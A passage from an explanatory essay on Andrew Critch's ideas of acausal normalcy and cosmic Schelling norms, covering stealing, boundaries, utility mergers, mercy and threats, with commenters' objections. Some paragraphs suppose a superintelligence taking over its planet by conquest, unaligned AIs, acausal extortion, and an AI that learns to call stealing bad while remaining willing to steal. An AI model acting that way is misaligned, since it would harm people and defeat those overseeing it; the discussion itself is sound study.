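4. **Noticing it drives convergence.** All the respondents are trying to give the same answer, and each expects the others to have seen which case is simpler.
5. **"Bad" is therefore the answer they would most often give.**

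This partly fills a gap in the 2023 post, in which a common practice becomes the endorsed one but nothing determines which practice starts out common. Critch now says that a norm becomes more common than the alternatives because there is a short argument that it helps civilizations survive and coordinate. He gives most weight to "scale-invariant" norms, which help in the same way among the members of a group, among groups, and among groups of groups. Such a norm can spread upward as groups combine, and it tends to produce larger civilizations, which make up more of the population answering. He argues in the same way that mutually beneficial trade is good.

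Critch considers the objection that defining stealing in terms of missing permission and upset expectations already assumes that stealing is bad. He largely accepts this. He says the starting argument has to be nearly trivial so that everyone can see it, and the interesting part is how reasoning about other people's reasoning then builds confidence. But people are already confident that stealing is bad, so the reasoning adds little. It would be more useful on questions that divide people, but a starting argument is hard to find for those. When Critch asks whether punishing a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man is good or bad, he can only speculate that the cosmic answer is "bad", because the question depends on facts about human biology and history that other civilizations may not share.

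A simple argument can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In one of Critch's examples, 10 per cent of the population answers "good" for a simple reason, 20 per cent answers "bad" for another simple reason, and 70 per cent answers "good" for a reason too complex for humans to follow. A human who sees only the simple reasons will guess "bad", and may well be wrong. The reviewer's spirals could be another example. Critch thinks most attempts to find a hidden argument in favor of stealing fail. He suspects someone could prove this, but he doesn't have a proof.

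### Whether others are asking the same question

One commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* argued that Critch had combined two questions, one about stealing from insiders and one about stealing from outsiders. A civilization that is happy to rob outsiders might agree that "bad" is the answer to the combined question but still find the question unnatural. Asked separately, it would naturally agree that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replied that theft between groups is theft at the next scale up, because the groups belong to something larger that can prosper through trade or perish through conflict. He conceded that if the question were whom it is better to steal from, the answer might be outsiders. The commenter found the argument from scale plausible but noted that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales, so groups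 may stay stuck in conflicts that individuals would escape.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, made a more basic objection. When he works with AI coding agents, he routinely ends one that has gone wrong and reclaims its resources, and his agents do the same to agents of their own. He imagined a civilization run like this, with countless agents serving the aims of one superintelligence that had taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat. Such a civilization might think stealing is good because asking permission wastes time, or the issue might never come up. Dai concluded that stealing stands out to humans because they cannot give one another the same values or create a loyal agent on demand to make full use of whatever they seize.

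Critch asked how often Dai intervenes, counting every token (a word or fragment of a word) that an agent produces as an opportunity. Critch said that if Dai takes over after more than half of them, it is odd to call it a separate agent, and if he rarely does, one should ask why. Dai thought this missed his main point. Another commenter argued that ending a coding agent is easy, which doesn't make it good, and that if an agent took years to train, its owner would give it a new task instead. This somewhat supports Dai, because how hard it is to replace an agent varies from one civilization to another.

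Dai first disagreed with the essay over its choice of question. He said Critch seemed to assume that everyone would try to converge on the same questions, while he expected norms to depend heavily on context. Critch replied that he had started from a mathematical description of agents and their boundaries, not from stealing as a human concern. He had noticed that agents which last tend to have their boundaries respected, and had then looked for an English word for not taking things out of those boundaries. He also said that trying to agree is a condition of the thought experiment, not an assumption about real civilizations. He claims only that real beings would mostly answer "bad" if they considered it. The exchange led him to add a section to the essay on telling the hypothetical part from the real part.

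The second reply narrows the claim to defend it. Dai's civilization could work out that "bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer without ever having had a reason to ask the question. Barring ties, every question with two answers has a cosmic Schelling answer, including questions about spirals, and the essay gives no method for finding out which questions other civilizations care about.

The answer also depends on who belongs to the population. Critch suggests that people who disagree about this could start from any reasonable distribution of minds, ask what distribution each of those minds would choose, average the answers, and repeat. A commenter worried that minds that give weight only to themselves would dominate the result. Suppose mind X divides its weight equally between itself and mind Y, while Y gives all its weight to itself. If they start with half each, X's share halves every round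 and is below 2 per cent after five rounds. Critch replied that civilizations do better when their members recognize that others exist and are useful. That is a reason to expect few minds like Y at the start, but the averaging would still favor any that were present.

Another commenter asked about stealing from civilizations with which one has no causal connection, the case that acausal normalcy is about. The first step of Critch's argument relies on how theft affects the survival of the civilization where it happens, but a norm about strangers who are permanently out of reach has no such effect. The commenter hoped that successful civilizations would extend the norms they had learned among neighbours to these strangers, and thought this more likely if power was widely shared than if one company had taken over the world. Critch replied that he expects people to settle on a notion of causation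 based on computation, under which the causal and acausal cases would no longer differ. The commenter asked whether anything selects for civilizations that think this way. Without such selection, the essay explains why distant civilizations would identify the same norm, but their reason for applying it to one another must still come from the correlated choices and proofs in the 2023 post.

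## Respect for boundaries, and whether the powerful would comply

Critch only begins to say which human values are likely to be acausally normal, and his partial answer concerns boundaries. *Acausal normalcy* defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. Skin separates the inside of a person's body from the outside, a fence separates a family's yard from the neighbours, and a firewall separates a local network from the rest of the internet. The separation is approximate because some things still cross it. Skin lets out sweat, and a firewall lets through traffic its owner has approved.

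Critch defines respecting a boundary as approaching it in a way that depends on the consent of whoever is on the other side. For example, a rule might require visitors to get consent before entering a home. Critch observes that many people find a rule that everyone should look up and copy each season's fashions shallower than this. He thinks that is because the fashion rule doesn't involve a boundary, though he leaves the argument for another time. Honesty and property also fit his definition. Someone who lets another person influence her beliefs has opened a mental boundary, and the other person should use that access to give her true and helpful beliefs. In the case of property, one company shouldn't have unlimited access to another's bank accounts.

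On the cosmic scale, aliens should get humanity's consent in some way before visiting Earth. Civilizations out of contact with ours should also get consent before they invade our surroundings with copies of themselves, their memes or their artifacts. Although nothing can travel from there to here, someone on Earth could work out what a distant civilization is like and build a copy of it, perhaps as one side of an acausal trade. The distant civilization couldn't ask for permission, so it would have to predict whether humanity would give it. Critch similarly urges readers to take time to decide whether they want such norms to affect their judgement, so that they have a chance to reject them.

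### Why boundaries would matter to everyone

Critch expects these norms to be widely shared for two reasons. Moral beings need boundaries to exist and function at all, and beings who reflect on what others could accept will probably find respect for boundaries agreeable. When a reader asked for examples, he suggested thinking of three everyday norms for each of the six kinds of boundary in his post. Anyone who reflects on one of these norms can easily imagine many others doing the same, because the boundary is there whatever anyone thinks of it, just as a cell has a membrane that any biologist who studies it will find. A fashion such as this season's hemlines can't be worked out from first principles in this way.

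Living things depend on boundaries, which explains why each would want its own boundary respected but not why it would respect anyone else's. An amoeba, for example, needs an intact membrane but feeds by engulfing other cells. To show that beings would respect each other's boundaries, Critch also needs them to be looking for a rule that all of them could accept.

The reviewer in LessWrong's 2023 Review who doubted Critch's use of proofs found the central role of boundaries "somewhat plausible but far from clear", and added that Critch had so far produced little compelling mathematics to support it. Payor's lemma shows how agents who fit a certain pattern come to cooperate, but Critch has no comparable theorem deriving respect for boundaries from a description of agents. His 2026 essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, also argues for such norms informally.

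### Merging values instead of agreeing on norms

A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* asked why the acausal economy should consist of norms. Each civilization might instead work out its ultimate values, write them as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) and merge it with everyone else's. They would then all maximize the combined function. Nobody would need a separate rule about entering homes, because the combined function would already determine when to enter one. The commenter didn't claim that this would happen, and later asked the people who had voted in agreement what they were agreeing with.

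Critch replied that agreeing to merge leaves a civilization quite vulnerable. It has to decide whether to merge, with whom, how far and by what formula. The formula could add the parties' utilities, as in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, or multiply them, as in the Nash bargaining solution. One party might also have turned itself into a "utility monster", with hugely exaggerated preferences, to exploit the merger.

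Suppose A and B must choose between two options, P and Q, and each counts having no deal as zero. The lower half of the table shows what happens if B multiplies all its figures by ten:

| | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| **Q** | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| **P, with B's scale inflated** | 6 | 60 | 66 | 360 |
| **Q, with B's scale inflated** | 1 | 90 | 91 | 90 |

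With honest figures, P has both the higher sum and the higher product. Once B multiplies its figures by ten, Q has the higher sum, so choosing by sum gives B its favorite option without B offering anything more. P still has the higher product, because both products grow tenfold. A deal that gives A nothing also has a product of zero, however much B gains. Critch cites the researcher Scott Garrabrant for the idea that adding utilities is more like having no boundary between the parties, and multiplying them more like having one.

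Rescaling doesn't change which deal has the larger product, but B can manipulate the result in other ways. If B falsely reports that P is worth only 1 to it, the products become 6 for P and 9 for Q. B could also threaten A, convincing it that refusing a deal will cost it 10. Measured from that worse starting point, A gains 16 from P and 11 from Q, so the products are 96 for P and 99 for Q, and Q is again chosen. The parties therefore need a rule about what counts as "no deal", including whether a threat may change it.

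Another commenter said that, without further information, the only way to merge utility functions is to take a weighted sum. That does not determine the weights, and multiplying B's utility function by ten has the same effect as giving B ten times the weight. Critch also pointed out that even a very simple combined function would need to be checked against every group of civilizations that might merge to overthrow it.

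His reply shows that a merger needs rules before it begins. But these could be just a few rules about formulas, weights and threats. The combined function would then decide everything else, and nothing in his reply guarantees that it would protect homes, bank accounts or planets. A third commenter wondered whether merging would look any different from global free trade, since the finite speed of light would force even a merged civilization to divide its work among separate agents. If those agents need boundaries to work, Critch's norms might reappear inside the merger, though only as far as they served its goals.

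### Civilizations with little to fear

The 2023 reviewer took Critch's post to imply that a paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants only to make paperclips, would be somewhat kind to humans if it followed acausal norms. The reviewer thought this far from clear, because the usual reason to be kind to others is that they will be kind in return, which matters less to agents that others can hardly threaten. It is also unclear whether humans would be among those treated kindly. They might not be advanced enough, or their treatment of animals might already have marked them as defectors, whom everyone else is free to treat as badly as humans treat animals.

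A commenter on the same post argued that people respect one another's boundaries because anyone who violates them meets resistance and may be badly hurt. The commenter didn't expect this to hold between humans and an AI that could replace them at every job. A reader on the EA Forum described a gradual version of the problem, in which agents become less interested in cooperation as they grow more powerful. Uncertainty about their own rank would make them more careful, and so would the risk of a weaker party punishing them out of pride, even if doing so hurt that party too. But the reader saw no reason for these effects to exactly cancel out the advantage of power, and concluded that the norms of powerful beings should get more weight.

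If that is right, the outcome depends heavily on who the powerful beings are. The commenter who proposed merging suspected that many of them were unaligned AIs (AIs that don't share their makers' values) that other civilizations had created by accident. Someone else expected the acausal economy to be aggressively expansionist, because the civilizations that seize the most resources end up controlling the most.

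In the discussion of Critch's 2026 essay, another reader thought coordination norms made obvious sense among beings within a few orders of magnitude of one another in power, but doubted that any such norm would stop a vastly stronger being from crushing a weaker one. The reader also wanted a better reason to respect the boundaries of grass. Critch agreed that the norms protect grass much less than they protect humans, but warned against treating a small moral value as zero. A superintelligence might care about humans roughly the way Critch cares about grass. That would be better than not caring at all, but people who care a little about grass still build houses on it.

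*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, an April 2026 post that LessWrong's users voted down to a score of −8, takes the doubt about membership further. It argues that norms against exploitation may hold only among minds fluent in acausal reasoning, which humans probably aren't. A superintelligence might still hesitate to exclude humans, in case a more complex mind excluded it in turn, but it might also be confident that no such mind existed. The post puts the burden of proof on those who think the norms cover humans, and Critch's arguments don't fully meet that burden, though the post doesn't show that humans are excluded.

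### The insurance argument

Critch's best reply to these doubts is in the comments on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. A reader asked whether it is good or bad to exclude powerless sentient beings from moral consideration and exploit them without limit, and suggested that the cosmic Schelling answer is "good". Critch speculated that it is "bad". He thinks sentient beings would generally like a kind of cosmic insurance contract in case they become powerless themselves. He thinks they would want mercy to be the norm strongly enough to say so, and would expect most others to say so too. He was less confident of this than of the verdict against stealing.

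This gives even a strong civilization a reason to approve of mercy. Whether it also has a reason to be merciful depends on its chance of meeting a stronger civilization that spares only those who have spared others. If it would gain 1 unit by plundering a weak neighbour but lose 100 if the stronger civilization plundered it, mercy is the better choice when that chance is above one in a hundred. A civilization that is certain nobody stronger exists doesn't have this reason, so the argument has the least force for the civilizations most dangerous to weak ones.

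LessWrong users had already argued about a similar proposal. One critic imagined lions who are told to spare gazelles because dragons may exist. The lions see no dragons, and those that ignore the warning eat more gazelles and have more offspring. The proposal's author replied that a civilization planning for millions or billions of years could not be so sure of never meeting a dragon, and that it would give up very little by leaving humans a small "island". This helps the argument, because a small sacrifice is worthwhile even against an unlikely danger. But the author was still guessing how likely the danger was, and the lions would have to guess too.

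The reader who had challenged Critch was unconvinced, because no powerful beings have come to defend Earth's sentient creatures. The reader also expected the first aliens that humans meet to be even more expansionist than humans. Critch answered that outsiders might already be observing Earth, and might judge how dangerous humanity is by how it treats other sentient life. The reader replied that, in that case, the observers don't care enough to step in.

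### Recognizing, endorsing and obeying a norm

Critch's essay distinguishes between recognizing, endorsing and adhering to a norm. A civilization recognizes a norm when it sees that the norm is the cosmic Schelling answer, endorses it when it tells its own members or others that the norm is good, and adheres to it when it follows the norm at least to some degree. A civilization can recognize a norm without endorsing it, or endorse it hypocritically and then break it.

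Critch gives the example of communities he has known where most people were having premarital sex. If a survey had asked them whether it was good or bad, and told them to match one another's answers, they would still have confidently chosen "bad". A norm may need very few followers to become the cosmic Schelling answer. In another of his examples, about 1 per cent of the population follows "X is good", almost nobody follows "X is bad" and the other 99 per cent has no norm on the subject. "Good" might still win if it is easy to work out that "X is good" is the more useful norm.

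Wei Dai asked whether a cosmic Schelling norm was an actual norm. Critch replied that he uses "norm" for a type of statement, which may have no followers. In this sense, the statement that it's good to ingest 3g of uranium mixed with applesauce on Tuesday afternoons is also a norm. He was pretty sure that essentially every cosmic Schelling norm has some followers, "if only few". His reply defends his definition, but norms that may have only a few followers are far from an acausal society whose members keep to shared rules.

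Even someone who recognizes these norms may have little reason to act on them. One commenter thought that if the question were whether people should follow their own moral sense or the cosmic Schelling answer, the cosmic Schelling answer would be to follow their own moral sense. Critch found this reasonable. He still argues for paying attention to the norms, because an agent with almost any goal benefits from being predictable to possible partners and from avoiding permanent hostility. That benefit shrinks for an agent that needs no partners and fears no enemies, as does the value of the insurance.

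### Threats that others would condemn

Critch applies the same distinction to force. He asks whether it is good or bad for one civilization to threaten another to take the other's resources and use them for its own values, and is "pretty sure" that the cosmic Schelling answer is "bad". He adds that violent invasions probably happen anyway, just as stealing and killing do. He speculates that Earth should spend something on defending itself, though he hasn't worked out how much. His argument therefore supports the claim that most civilizations would condemn threats, but not that all of them would refrain from making them.

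Condemnation could deter threats if it came with a penalty. Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the target gives in, and loses 1 if the target refuses, because it always carries out its threats. It gains on average when the chance of the target giving in is above about 9 per cent. If other civilizations refuse to trade with anyone who makes threats, and the threatener loses 5 as a result, the chance must be above about 55 per cent. The penalty has this effect only if enough civilizations refuse to trade, rather than just agreeing that threats are bad, and the threatener predicts that they will refuse.

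Forum writing about acausal extortion gives other reasons, independent of norms, to doubt that threats against humans would work. An extortionist would prefer that its victim believe the threat without its having to use resources to carry it out. One LessWrong user pointed out that a human can't tell a superintelligence that would follow through from one that would only pretend, so the superintelligence gains nothing by following through. People also can't tell what an extortionist would want. For every imagined AI that punishes those who didn't help it, there may be another that punishes those who did. People who never give in also make poor targets, and another user argued that whether acausal extortion works is a choice.

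*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* answers that many people remain frightened despite such arguments, and treats their fear as a sign that the threat may work. But an extortionist gains when people obey, and people can be very frightened without obeying.

Refusal is a less reliable defense between two powerful agents. A target that always refuses gives threateners a reason to leave it alone, but a threatener that always carries out its threats gives targets a reason to give in. If both commit themselves first, the threat is carried out and both lose. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. Another LessWrong commenter agreed that extortion between AIs and humans probably doesn't work, but worried about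 what happens after advanced AI exists, when one of the parties would no longer be a human with a poor model of the other. Norms against threats would be most useful then, but Critch's argument doesn't include an estimate of how many agents would follow them.

### What the norms could do about AI

Critch strongly suspects that acausal norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically. He notes that humans have had moral philosophy for a long time and still treat one another badly in many ways. His post therefore offers no comprehensive solution to AI safety or extinction risk.

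A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* went further and called the norms irrelevant for now. Civilizations might well be able to work them out, but the commenter described the years before superintelligence as a time for "ruinous trades", not a settled state shaped by shared rules. On this view, humans who build large language models are consenting to let unknown minds into their world, and because they can't interpret the models, they are signing contracts without reading them. Any norms among older minds elsewhere would do little for newcomers this careless. Critch agreed that existing norms are unlikely to matter much to how the transition to superintelligence turns out, and said that humans seem quite likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon.

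The philosopher Nick Bostrom has drawn a more hopeful conclusion from a similar picture. He calls the powers whose preferences might set norms for the cosmos the "cosmic host". *What can we say about the cosmic host* breaks his 2024 argument into five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Some form of rationality is a useful guide to how superintelligences and alien civilizations behave.
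2. At least some of these civilizations can coordinate on a large scale, including acausally.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos at large.
4. Some of these preferences are morally binding on humans, or give humans prudential reasons to comply.
5. A superintelligence could discover what the preferences are.

If all five assumptions hold, a superintelligence could help humanity find and follow cosmic norms, and the host might prefer that humanity build one. Critch could accept all five and still keep his warning, because a superintelligence able to discover the norms might never look for them, or might find them and not care about them.

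In 2026, Critch still claimed only a modest role for the norms. He wrote that they won't necessarily control AIs, since any free enough being can defect from a moral principle that doesn't interest it. But he thinks humans and AIs are less likely to destroy each other if both pay some attention to principles that hold at every scale, and that groups of humans are less likely to fight needless wars with AI. He also suspects that AI is easier to align with cosmic Schelling norms than with arbitrary ones, "for better or for worse", and says this probably deserves a separate essay. That essay would have to address the difference between recognizing a norm and obeying it, because an AI could learn to answer that stealing is bad and remain just as willing to steal.
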